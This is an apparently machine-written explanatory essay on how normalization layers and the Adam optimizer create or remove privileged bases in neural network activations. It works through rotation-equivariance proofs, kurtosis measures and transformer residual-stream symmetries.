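# How normalization layers create or destroy privileged bases in neural networks

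## What a privileged basis is and what normalization layers compute

A neural network turns an input into an output through many successive layers. Each layer passes the next a list of numbers called the activation vector, and each entry in the list is a coordinate. A layer has a privileged basis when architecture or training makes its individual coordinates differ from arbitrary mixtures of coordinates. Normalization layers, a standard part of large networks, rescale activation vectors to keep the numbers in a workable range. Some rescale each coordinate separately and others treat the vector almost as a whole, so the choice of normalization may affect whether a layer has a privileged basis.

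This matters to interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent. Researchers can easily examine the coordinates one by one because there are a limited number of them. But if the coordinates are arbitrary, this reveals little, and researchers need another method to find the informative mixtures of coordinates.

### Vectors, bases and rotations

The activation vector (3, 4) is an arrow of length 5 that reaches three units along one axis and four along the other. On a new pair of perpendicular axes, one along (0.6, 0.8) and the other along (−0.8, 0.6), its coordinates are 0.6·3 + 0.8·4 = 5 and −0.8·3 + 0.6·4 = 0. Only the arrow's coordinates have changed, from (3, 4) to (5, 0). Each set of axes is a basis, and infinitely many bases describe the same arrow equally well.

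A direction is a vector of length 1. The coordinate axes are directions, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly every direction is a mixture of many axes. A rotation changes one set of perpendicular axes into another through multiplication by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves all lengths and angles.

Whether the choice of axes matters depends on what the network does next. Suppose the next layer multiplies the two coordinates by the weights 2 and 1 and adds the results: 2·3 + 1·4 = 10. In the new axes the weights become 2 and −1, and the sum is 2·5 − 1·0 = 10 again. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, write this in general form for a network of two weight matrices, $f(x) = W_2W_1x$. For any orthogonal matrix $O$,

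$$f(x) = W_2W_1x = (W_2O^{-1})(OW_1)x .$$

The intermediate vector changes from $W_1x$ to $OW_1x$ but the output stays the same, so a single coordinate of that vector need not represent anything in particular.

Most layers also contain an activation function, which breaks the equivalence. ReLU, a common one, replaces every negative coordinate with zero, so it turns (4, −3) into (4, 0). In the new axes, the same arrow has coordinates (0, −5), which ReLU turns into (0, 0). The result now depends on the choice of axes, since ReLU keeps most of the arrow in one basis but removes all of it in the other. A coordinate that comes directly out of an elementwise activation function like ReLU is a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) also reserves the word for coordinates of a privileged basis, although other authors use it for any coordinate.

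### Three senses of "privileged"

Researchers use the term for three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

One sense of the term concerns architecture. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines a privileged basis as one where some aspect of the architecture encourages features, the properties of the input that a network represents, to line up with the coordinates. An operation permits such a basis if its result depends on the axes, as ReLU's does. One can check this by hand before any training.

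Another sense is statistical. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes a privileged basis as specific coordinate directions whose statistics differ systematically from the rest of the geometry. To find one, a researcher has to record a trained network's activations and compare their statistics along the coordinate axes with those along randomly rotated axes.

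The remaining sense concerns whether a coordinate responds to something a human can name, such as a curve in an image or a legal phrase in a text.

None of these guarantees the next. Elhage and colleagues (2022) stress that features often fail to align with neurons even where an activation function privileges them. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which they attribute to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has coordinates by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. An architecture can therefore favour a basis whose coordinates are hard to interpret. A coordinate can also be statistically extreme without representing anything in particular. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe that certain coordinates of language models are large for nearly every input, which suggests to them that these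 coordinates carry no input-specific information.

The 2022 paper also calls a privileged basis the minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. That is reasonable if "privileged" covers what training does as well as what the architecture favours. In language models, these differ in the part of the network where normalization is applied.

### Where normalization sits in a transformer

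Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of $d$ coordinates, where $d$ is the width of the model. Each layer then adds its output to this vector. Elhage and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream.

Two kinds of block alternate along the stream. An attention block moves information between tokens. It computes a query for each token, compares it with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, converts the scores into shares that sum to 1 (a step known as softmax), and uses the shares to average a third set of vectors, the values. The MLP, or feed-forward block, works on one token at a time: it expands the vector to a larger width, typically three or four times $d$ by the account of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*,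 applies an activation function, and projects the result back down to $d$ coordinates. For the Llama family of models they write both kinds of block in one formula:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)).$$

$h_i$ is the residual stream of one token before block $i$, and $F_i$ is the attention or MLP computation. (For attention, $F_i$ also takes the normalized vectors of other tokens as input.) One more normalization follows the last block, just before the matrix that converts the stream into next-token predictions.

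This layout is pre-norm. The block works on a normalized copy of the stream, and its output is added to the stream without normalization. Large values can therefore build up in the stream, and one added by an early block stays there until a later block cancels it. The original transformer was post-norm, meaning that it normalized the sum itself, $h_{i+1} = \mathrm{Norm}(h_i + F_i(h_i))$ (*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, 2020). According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), pre-norm became the standard because post-norm has trouble with exploding gradients, which make training unstable.

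There are exceptions. Raschka, a writer on model architectures, points out that OLMo 2 places its normalization closer to post-norm and that Gemma 3 normalizes both before and after each block. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family that widens the stream from one vector of $d$ coordinates to several such vectors, while each layer still receives an input of width $d$. According to Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, there are four parallel streams, and learned mappings mix them between layers.

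Elhage and colleagues (2021) classify the tokens, attention shares and MLP neurons as having a privileged basis on architectural grounds, and the residual stream, queries, keys and values as having none. Their argument for the residual stream is the same as in the two-matrix example. Every block takes its input through a learned matrix and adds its output through another, so one could rotate the stream and all those matrices to match and get the same model. This argument omits normalization, which is applied between the stream and every input matrix. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) therefore names the per-coordinate multipliers of normalization layers as an exception, and adds that a privileged basis emerges in practice anyway.

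### What the three layers compute

The activations at one point in a network can be arranged in a table with a row for each example and a column for each coordinate. In a language model, each token counts as an example. Let $x_{ij}$ be coordinate $j$ of example $i$. Normalization layers differ mainly in whether they average down the columns or along the rows.

BatchNorm goes down the columns. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, compute a mean and a variance for each coordinate over a batch of $m$ training examples:

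$$y_{ij} = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_j^2+\epsilon}} + \beta_j,\qquad \mu_j=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m x_{ij},\qquad \sigma_j^2=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m (x_{ij}-\mu_j)^2 .$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Each coordinate has its own learned multiplier $\gamma_j$, called the gain, and its own learned shift $\beta_j$. Ioffe and Szegedy's ideal was full whitening, which also removes the correlations between coordinates, and they considered the formula $\mathrm{Cov}[x]^{-1/2}(x-\mathrm{E}[x])$. It required too much computation, so they normalized each coordinate separately. Whitening by that formula works the same way in any rotated basis, whereas per-coordinate normalization depends on the axes. Ioffe and Szegedy also put BatchNorm immediately before the activation function, where the axes already matter.

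After training, BatchNorm replaces the batch statistics $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ with fixed estimates. The layer then does only one multiplication and one addition per coordinate, which can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

LayerNorm goes along the rows. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, wanted a method that would not depend on batch size and would suit recurrent networks, which process sequences of varying length. Their layer takes its statistics from the $d$ coordinates of a single example:

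$$y_{ij} = g_j\,\frac{x_{ij}-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} + b_j,\qquad \mu_i=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d x_{ij},\qquad \sigma_i^2=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d (x_{ij}-\mu_i)^2 .$$

All coordinates of an example share the same mean and divisor, but the gain $g_j$ and shift $b_j$ differ between coordinates.

RMSNorm drops the mean. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the rescaling in LayerNorm did the useful work and the centring did not, and kept only a division by the root-mean-square size:

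$$y_{ij} = g_j\,\frac{x_{ij}}{\mathrm{RMS}(x_i)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x_i)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d x_{ij}^2} .$$

Before the gain is applied, every output vector has length $\sqrt d$. LayerNorm and RMSNorm coincide when the mean of the coordinates is zero. Zhang and Sennrich reported that RMSNorm performed comparably to LayerNorm and reduced running time by 7% to 64%. *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026) notes that most open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

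Normalization layers differ in how they treat a coordinate that stands out. Without gains and shifts, RMSNorm divides the vector (1, 1, 1, 9) by about 4.58 and returns roughly (0.22, 0.22, 0.22, 1.96). LayerNorm subtracts 3, divides by about 3.46 and returns roughly (−0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73). The last coordinate is still the largest in both cases. Under RMSNorm, its size also causes the other coordinates to shrink to about a fifth of their original values. BatchNorm's output for this vector depends on the rest of the batch. If the last coordinate is close to 9 in every example, BatchNorm subtracts about 9 and scales the remaining variation to variance 1, so the coordinate no longer stands out.

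Experimenters have also varied the gain. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, test RMSNorm without a gain. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, replace its $d$ gains with a single number $\alpha$, which makes the operation the same in every rotated basis. For standard RMSNorm, Sun and colleagues omit the gain from their formulas because the weight matrix that follows can absorb it.

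### Measuring whether coordinates stand out

Three terms describe extremes found in trained transformers. An outlier dimension is a fixed coordinate of the residual stream whose value is unusually large for most tokens; Qiu and colleagues call it a residual sink. A massive activation, or spike, is an extreme value in a few coordinates of a few tokens, most often the first token of the text. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content.

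To detect a privileged basis without choosing a threshold for "large", Elhage and colleagues (2023) use kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails. They treat the $d$ coordinates of one token as a sample of numbers and compute

$$K_{\text{token}}(x)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2\right)^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the coordinates, and then average the result over many tokens. The fourth power makes the measure very sensitive to a few large entries. A Gaussian distribution, the ordinary bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3.

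They argue that a representation without a privileged basis should also score about 3. If nothing favours the coordinate axes, each feature should lie along a random direction. The standard way to draw a random direction is to fill a vector with independent Gaussian numbers and rescale it to length 1, so its coordinates look like a Gaussian sample. A token's activation vector is a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature, and sums of independent Gaussians are Gaussian. For a single random direction with $d$ coordinates, the expected score without subtracting the mean is $3d/(d+2)$, which is 2.995 for the 1,280 coordinates of the model in their experiments.

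They checked the measure by applying a random rotation to real activations from that model, and the kurtosis came out almost exactly at 3. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) similarly reports that mixing coordinates with a dense orthogonal matrix shrinks excess kurtosis, the amount above 3, by a factor of order $1/d$. This happens because each new coordinate combines many old ones, which makes extreme values less pronounced.

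A mean well above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a mean of 3 does not rule one out. The same authors point out that the strengths of the features could themselves follow a Gaussian distribution. A network could then store one feature per coordinate, with perfect alignment, and still score 3. They consider this unlikely where features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. A high score also does not show what a coordinate means.

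He and colleagues use a different kurtosis. They first compute the root-mean-square size of each coordinate over $n$ inputs, and only then ask how uneven these $d$ sizes are:

$$s_j=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_{ij}^2},\qquad K_{\text{coord}}(X)=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2} .$$

The result is 1 when all coordinates have the same typical size, and it approaches the width $d$ when one coordinate dwarfs the rest.

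Figures from the two measures are not comparable, even though papers call both of them kurtosis. The gap is easy to see with artificial data. Fill a table of 1,000 tokens by 1,000 coordinates with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, plant some large values, and calculate both measures:

| Planted values | Mean single-token kurtosis | Kurtosis of per-coordinate RMS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
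| The same coordinate equals 20 for every token | about 83 | about 82 |
| One coordinate equals 20 for each token, a different one each time | about 83 | 1 |
| One coordinate equals 1,000 for a single token | about 4 | about 251 |

A persistent outlier dimension, as in the second row, raises both measures. In the third row, every token has a coordinate that stands out, as might happen if each coordinate represented its own rare feature. The per-coordinate measure does not detect this pattern because the coordinates' sizes even out over the tokens. A lone massive activation barely changes the single-token average but raises the per-coordinate measure into the hundreds.

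The two measures also have different baselines for a randomly oriented representation. The single-token measure is about 3 regardless of how similar the tokens are. The per-coordinate measure ranges from 1, when the tokens point in many unrelated directions, to about 3, when they all point the same way.

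## What symmetry arguments prove about each normalization layer

Kurtosis describes a trained network. To check by hand whether an operation even permits a privileged basis, take the operation $f$ and an orthogonal matrix $Q$. (Reflections and reorderings of the coordinates count as rotations here, since they also preserve lengths and angles.) The operation is rotation-equivariant if

$$f(Qx) = Q\,f(x)$$

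for every vector $x$ and every $Q$. Rotating the input then rotates the output in the same way and changes nothing else. Such an operation cannot favour the coordinate axes, because it works identically in every set of perpendicular axes.

### RMSNorm and its gain

Without its gain, RMSNorm rescales every vector to length $\sqrt d$, so one can write it as $n(x) = \sqrt d\,x/\lVert x\rVert$. A rotation preserves length, since $\lVert Qx\rVert^2 = x^\top Q^\top Q x = x^\top x$, and therefore

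$$n(Qx) = \sqrt d\,\frac{Qx}{\lVert Qx\rVert} = Q\,\sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} = Q\,n(x).$$

The arrow (3, 4) has coordinates (5, 0) in the rotated axes used earlier. RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13) and (5, 0) into about (1.41, 0), which are the same arrow in the two sets of axes. Real implementations add a small constant $\epsilon$ under the square root. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) points out that the proof still holds, because the divisor still depends only on the arrow's length.

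The gain breaks the rotational symmetry. It multiplies the normalized vector by a diagonal matrix $G$ with entries $g_1,\dots,g_d$, and $GQ = QG$ holds for every rotation $Q$ only if all the gains are equal. With gains of 2 and 1, the vector (0.85, 1.13) becomes (1.70, 1.13), which has length 2.04. In rotated axes where the same starting vector is (1.41, 0), the same gains produce (2.83, 0), which has length 2.83. Because the lengths differ, the two results can't be the same vector written in different axes.

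This dependence is easy to remove from a finished network. The next step after normalization is multiplication by a weight matrix $W$, and

$$W\bigl(G\,n(x)\bigr) = (WG)\,n(x).$$

One can drop the gain by storing $WG$ in place of $W$. Where several matrices read the same normalized vector, as the query, key and value matrices do, each is multiplied by $G$. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, folds the gains in this way before applying any rotations. Folding also proves that networks without gains can compute every function that networks with gains can.

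Training is different. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) remarks that moving the gains into the next weights is, for training, equivalent to removing them. A single coordinate shows why. Suppose it passes through a gain $g$ and then a weight $w$, so that only the product $u = wg$ affects the output, and let $L'$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $u$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ by $-\eta g L'$ and $g$ by $-\eta w L'$. To first order, the product changes by

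$$\Delta u = -\eta\,(g^2 + w^2)\,L',$$

whereas a folded weight would change by $-\eta L'$. If $g = w = 1$, the product moves twice as far as the folded weight. If $g = 2$ and $w = 0.5$, it moves 4.25 times as far, although the network computes exactly the same function in both cases. Gains thus give each coordinate its own effective learning rate, and that rate belongs to the coordinate axes and not to any other directions.

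### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe this geometrically. Let $\mathbf 1$ be the vector (1, 1, …, 1). Subtracting the mean removes the part of $x$ that points along $\mathbf 1$, and LayerNorm then rescales the remainder to length $\sqrt d$:

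$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \sqrt d\,\frac{Mx}{\lVert Mx\rVert},\qquad M = I - \tfrac1d\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top .$$

This is the layer before its gain and shift are applied. The matrix $M$ projects vectors onto the $(d-1)$-dimensional subspace perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$.

Two vectors of equal length are enough to show that LayerNorm is not rotation-equivariant:

| Input | Length | RMSNorm | LayerNorm |
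|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Since the inputs have the same length, some rotation turns one into the other. A rotation-equivariant layer would have to return two outputs of equal length as well. RMSNorm does, with length 2 each time. LayerNorm returns one vector of length 2 and one of length 0, because (2, 2, 2, 2) lies entirely along $\mathbf 1$. (The constant $\epsilon$ saves it from dividing zero by zero.)

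LayerNorm still commutes with every rotation that maps $\mathbf 1$ to itself or to $-\mathbf 1$. Such a rotation commutes with $M$, so the proof for RMSNorm applies to the projected vector. Many of these rotations mix coordinates thoroughly. For example, reflecting (4, 0, 0, 0) along the direction (½, ½, −½, −½), which is perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$, gives (2, −2, 2, 2), and LayerNorm turns this into (0.58, −1.73, 0.58, 0.58). Applying LayerNorm first gives (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), and reflecting that vector gives the same result.

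The direction that LayerNorm singles out makes the same angle with every coordinate axis. A gain-free LayerNorm therefore treats the first axis, (1, 0, 0, 0), the same way as (½, −½, ½, ½) or any other unit vector whose coordinates sum to 1. If a trained network has one enormous coordinate, mean subtraction alone cannot explain why that value lies along an axis.

Counting parameters also shows how much symmetry is lost. A rotation in $d$ dimensions has $d(d-1)/2$ free parameters, and fixing one direction removes $d-1$ of them. For a stream of 1,280 coordinates, that is 1,279 out of 818,560, or about 0.16%. Elhage and colleagues (2023) likewise call the basis dependence of standard LayerNorm "admittedly small".

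Mean subtraction may matter even less in practice. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and found that the hidden vectors had on average no component along $\mathbf 1$. They conclude that the subtraction is redundant. However, vectors with no relation to $\mathbf 1$ would give much the same result, because in 4,096 dimensions a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 1/64 with any fixed direction.

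Even this small exception disappears if we consider only the function a network computes, because a LayerNorm transformer can be converted into an RMSNorm transformer that computes the same function. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for shrinking trained language models, does this by multiplying every matrix that writes to the residual stream by $M$ and subtracting the mean from each token's initial vector. Everything added to the stream then has mean zero, so the stream does too, and LayerNorm's mean subtraction has no effect. The gain is absorbed into the next matrix as before, and the shift is absorbed into the bias added to that matrix's output.

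### BatchNorm and full whitening

BatchNorm depends on the axes far more directly, because it divides each coordinate by that coordinate's own standard deviation. Take a batch of two-dimensional vectors whose coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. BatchNorm, before its gain and shift, halves the first coordinate and leaves the spread of the second alone. Both variances are then 1 and the correlation is still zero. Now rotate the original batch by 45 degrees and normalize again. The covariance matrices before and after BatchNorm are

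$$\begin{pmatrix}2.5 & 1.5\\ 1.5 & 2.5\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.6\\ 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The coordinates now have a correlation of 0.6. Rotating the first result could not produce this correlation, because uncorrelated coordinates with equal variances stay uncorrelated under any rotation. BatchNorm is therefore not rotation-equivariant.

Yet the same calculation shows that BatchNorm's standardization step erases one kind of evidence for a privileged basis, a coordinate with an unusually large typical size. The step gives every coordinate variance 1, however unequal the variances were before, so the per-coordinate kurtosis introduced above is exactly 1. The learned gain and shift can make the sizes unequal again. Gupta and colleagues note that BatchNorm has $2d$ statistics and $2d$ learned parameters, enough for the network to undo the standardization completely.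 LayerNorm's gain and shift cannot undo its standardization, because its statistics differ from vector to vector.

BatchNorm equalizes the variance along the axes, but the variance can still differ in other directions. In the rotated batch, the variance after BatchNorm is 1 along both axes, 1.6 along one diagonal and 0.4 along the other, so the axes stand out because their variances are equal.

Full whitening, Ioffe and Szegedy's original ideal, avoids this. It multiplies the centred vectors by $C^{-1/2}$, where $C$ is their covariance. Rotated vectors have covariance $QCQ^\top$, and

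$$\bigl(QCQ^\top\bigr)^{-1/2}Qx = Q\,C^{-1/2}Q^\top Q x = Q\,C^{-1/2}x,$$

so this operation is rotation-equivariant. Its output has the identity matrix as its covariance, and $Q I Q^\top = I$ for any rotation. Every direction has variance 1, and the coordinates are uncorrelated in every basis. Means, variances and correlations then contain no trace of preferred axes.

After whitening, statistics beyond the mean and covariance can still reveal the axes. For example, the four points (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2) are already white. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (±1, ±1), which have the same covariance but a different relation to the axes, and whitening preserves this difference. Each point in the first set has only one nonzero coordinate, as if every coordinate represented its own feature, while each point in the second set has coordinates of equal magnitude.

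*KroQuant* (2026), a method for compressing image-generation models, includes a numerical check of these proofs. The check takes 32 random vectors of 64 coordinates, rotates them, normalizes them, rotates them back, and compares the results with direct normalization. The largest deviation in any entry was 0.0000017 for RMSNorm, which is rounding error, but 0.92 for LayerNorm and 1.3 for BatchNorm. For AdaRMSNorm, a variant with per-coordinate multipliers, it was 4.4. The check confirms which layers fail, but the size of the deviation is a poor guide to how badly they fail, since LayerNorm's 0.92 comes from removing a single direction out of 64.

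### Rotating a whole residual stream

A transformer without normalization allows the rotation of its residual stream, as Elhage and colleagues argued in 2021. The results for RMSNorm extend the argument to real models. After folding the gains, and converting any LayerNorm to RMSNorm, choose a single rotation $Q$ and change every matrix that touches the stream:

$$E \to QE,\qquad W_{\text{out}} \to QW_{\text{out}},\qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}}Q^\top,\qquad W_U \to W_UQ^\top .$$

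$E$ holds each token's initial vector, $W_{\text{out}}$ writes a block's result to the stream, $W_{\text{in}}$ reads the block's input, and $W_U$ converts the final stream into predictions. Biases that a block adds to the stream rotate the same way as $W_{\text{out}}$.

Ashkboos and colleagues prove that the new network is equivalent to the old one by following a token through it. The stream starts as $Qh$ instead of $h$, and RMSNorm returns $Q\,n(h)$. The first matrix of the block then computes $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Q\,n(h) = W_{\text{in}}\,n(h)$, so the inside of the block receives the same input as before. The block's output is rotated by $Q$, so adding it to the stream gives the original sum rotated by $Q$. This repeats at every block, and $W_U Q^\top$ cancels the rotation at the end. All blocks have to use the same $Q$ because their outputs add up in one stream.

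Each coordinate of the new stream is an arbitrary mixture of the old ones, but the two networks give the same output for every input. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* uses this to prove that an attacker cannot determine a model's last weight matrix exactly by querying it, because models with different last matrices can give identical answers to every query. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) adds that $Q$ may be a rectangular matrix with perpendicular columns of length 1, which makes the stream wider without changing the function.

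Without normalization, any invertible matrix could replace $Q$, including one that stretches a single coordinate a hundredfold. RMSNorm allows only rotations because it divides by the vector's length, which stretching changes. It therefore adds some structure to the stream by fixing the unit of length in each direction, but it doesn't fix any axes.

We can rotate the residual stream even though the blocks contain operations that depend on the axes. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) observes that these operations need not be equivariant, because the input matrix cancels the rotation before they begin. Nothing cancels a rotation of an MLP's hidden layer, because the activation function acts directly on its coordinates.

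In fact, no useful elementwise activation function is rotation-equivariant. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that applying the same function $\phi$ to every coordinate commutes with all rotations only if $\phi$ is linear. A short version of the argument needs just two coordinates. Rotating by 180 degrees leaves the zero vector unchanged but reverses the output, so $\phi(0) = -\phi(0)$, and $\phi(0)$ must be 0. Now rotate $(a, 0)$ by an angle $\theta$ to get $(a\cos\theta, a\sin\theta)$. Comparing the first coordinates on both sides of the definition gives

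$$\phi(a\cos\theta) = \cos\theta\;\phi(a).$$

As $\theta$ varies, $\cos\theta$ takes every value from −1 to 1, so for any $a$, $\phi$ is a straight line through zero between $-a$ and $a$. Apart from its attention and normalization, a network with only linear activation functions would collapse into a single matrix multiplication. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the function the network computes, provided that the neighbouring matrices are reordered to match, but mixing the neurons does. The architecture therefore gives the neurons a privileged basis, which no change to the normalization layers would remove.

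Singh notes that rotating an attention head's query and key matrices together leaves its attention scores unchanged, because the scores depend on the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. Some models also normalize queries and keys, but Singh omits that step to keep the symmetry exact.

BatchNorm is an unusual case because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights after training. The activation function therefore ties a finished image network to particular axes. BatchNorm's own dependence on the axes affects the network during training.

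### From the function to the training process

Training may not produce equivalent networks with equal probability. If it favours some axes, a privileged basis can emerge in a stream even when the architecture allows any rotation.

Plain gradient descent does not favour any. Let $L(w)$ be the loss as a function of the weights, and let $\tilde L(w) = L(Q^\top w)$ be the same landscape after a rotation. By the chain rule, the gradient of $\tilde L$ at the rotated point $Qw$ is $Q\nabla L(w)$. One step from there leads to

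$$Qw - \eta\,Q\nabla L(w) = Q\bigl(w - \eta\nabla L(w)\bigr),$$

the rotated version of the original step. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give this proof for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from small batches of data, and note that it also holds with momentum. By induction, the whole path rotates with the landscape.

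Rotating the residual stream does not change the loss, so $\tilde L$ and $L$ are the same function. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) states that two transformers that differ only by such a rotation produce identical outputs at every step of SGD if they see the same data in the same order.

Real training starts from one particular set of weights, so the argument also requires that the random initial weights be as likely as any rotated version of them. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) sets out this condition for fully connected networks. Independent Gaussian weights of equal variance meet it, but independent weights from a uniform distribution do not, because they fill a cube, whose corners point in particular directions. Any penalty on the weights must also be symmetric under rotation, as the usual penalty on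 the sum of their squares is.

When all this holds and the gains are absent, an RMSNorm transformer trained by gradient descent is as likely to reach any given final state as any rotated version of it. Some directions in the stream can still be more active than others. A run could even produce one direction with huge values, but that direction would be random, so it would be spread over many coordinates unless it happened to line up with an axis. With LayerNorm, the same conclusion holds for rotations that leave the all-ones direction unchanged.

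### Why Adam depends on the basis

Language models are rarely trained with plain gradient descent. Adam, the standard choice, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g_t$ and one of the squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. Squaring and division act on each weight separately. Singh attributes the problem to the squaring, because squaring a vector's entries and then rotating the result gives a different answer from rotating the vector and then squaring its entries.

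On the first step, Adam's bias correction makes $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$. Ignoring $\epsilon$, Adam then moves every weight up or down by exactly $\eta$, whatever the size of its gradient. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) uses this fact to prove that Adam is not rotation-equivariant. The proof uses the loss $L = 2x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and a rotation whose new coordinates are $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$.

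Suppose gradient descent and Adam both start at (1, 1), where the gradient is (4, 2), with a learning rate of 0.1. Gradient descent moves to (1 − 0.4, 1 − 0.2) = (0.6, 0.8). Adam subtracts 0.1 from both coordinates and arrives at (0.9, 0.9).

In the new coordinates, the starting point is (1.41, 0) and the gradient is (4.24, 1.41). Gradient descent moves to (0.99, −0.14), and Adam to (1.31, −0.10). Converting these points back to the original coordinates allows a direct comparison:

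| Axes used for the update | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.90, 0.90) |
| Rotated, then converted back | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.86, 1.00) |

Gradient descent reaches the same point in both cases. Adam moves diagonally in one and changes only $x_1$ in the other, although the loss and the starting point are the same.

*Optimization Geometry of Equivalent Brownian RKHS Representations* (2026) proves that Adam commutes only with those rotations that are signed permutations, which reorder the coordinates and flip some of their signs. The proof again uses the first step, where Adam's direction is $g/(|g|+\epsilon)$, entry by entry. Suppose the gradient is very large and points along axis $j$. Adam's direction is then almost exactly $e_j$, and rotating it gives $Qe_j$. If the gradient is rotated first, Adam replaces each nonzero entry of $Qe_j$ with 1 or −1. The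 two results agree only if every entry of $Qe_j$ is 0, 1 or −1. Since $Qe_j$ has length 1, exactly one entry is nonzero, so the rotation must send each axis to a coordinate axis, possibly reversing its direction. Li and colleagues, and *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022), also list Adam among the methods with only these symmetries.

Adam's axes are in weight space, but in a transformer they line up with the axes of the residual stream because each entry of $W_{\text{out}}$ connects one hidden value of a block to one stream coordinate. Rotating the stream replaces $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$, whose entries mix weights that fed different coordinates. Adam scales the update to each entry by that entry's own gradient history, so it treats the mixed weights differently from the originals. Singh trained pairs of small transformers that started as rotated copies of each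 other inside their attention heads, and the pairs diverged at the first step under Adam but not under SGD.

An optimizer can adapt its step sizes without a preferred basis. If it uses one average of the squared gradients over all weights, instead of a separate average for each weight, the divisor depends only on the gradient's length, and the proof for gradient descent applies again. Xie and colleagues call this variant AdaSGD. Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, also passes Singh's test. It rebuilds each update to stretch all the directions it acts on equally, and this procedure is the same in any rotated basis.

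### What a symmetry can and cannot rule out

The proofs show that if every part of the architecture and training process is symmetric, no systematic preference for coordinate axes can arise, at any scale or on any data. They do not show that an asymmetric part must produce one. If an experiment finds such a preference, some part was not symmetric. In a standard RMSNorm transformer, the candidates are the gains, Adam, the initialization and floating-point rounding, which the proofs ignore by assuming exact arithmetic.

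A broken symmetry, by contrast, proves very little. The derivation for Adam shows that its path depends on the axes, but not whether activations will grow along them or by how much. Adam's dependence on the axes could instead have evened out the coordinates, as BatchNorm's does with their variances. Gain-free RMSNorm's symmetry prevents it from determining which axis a large value follows, but the layer could still affect whether large values develop. When He and colleagues trained a transformer that used it with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the model developed outliers, and its kurtosis was higher than that of the transformers with the other normalization layers they compared.

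## Image networks trained with and without batch normalization

Experiments on image networks suggest that BatchNorm makes individual coordinates less meaningful, even though it treats each coordinate separately. However, the most direct comparison describes only one network with BatchNorm.

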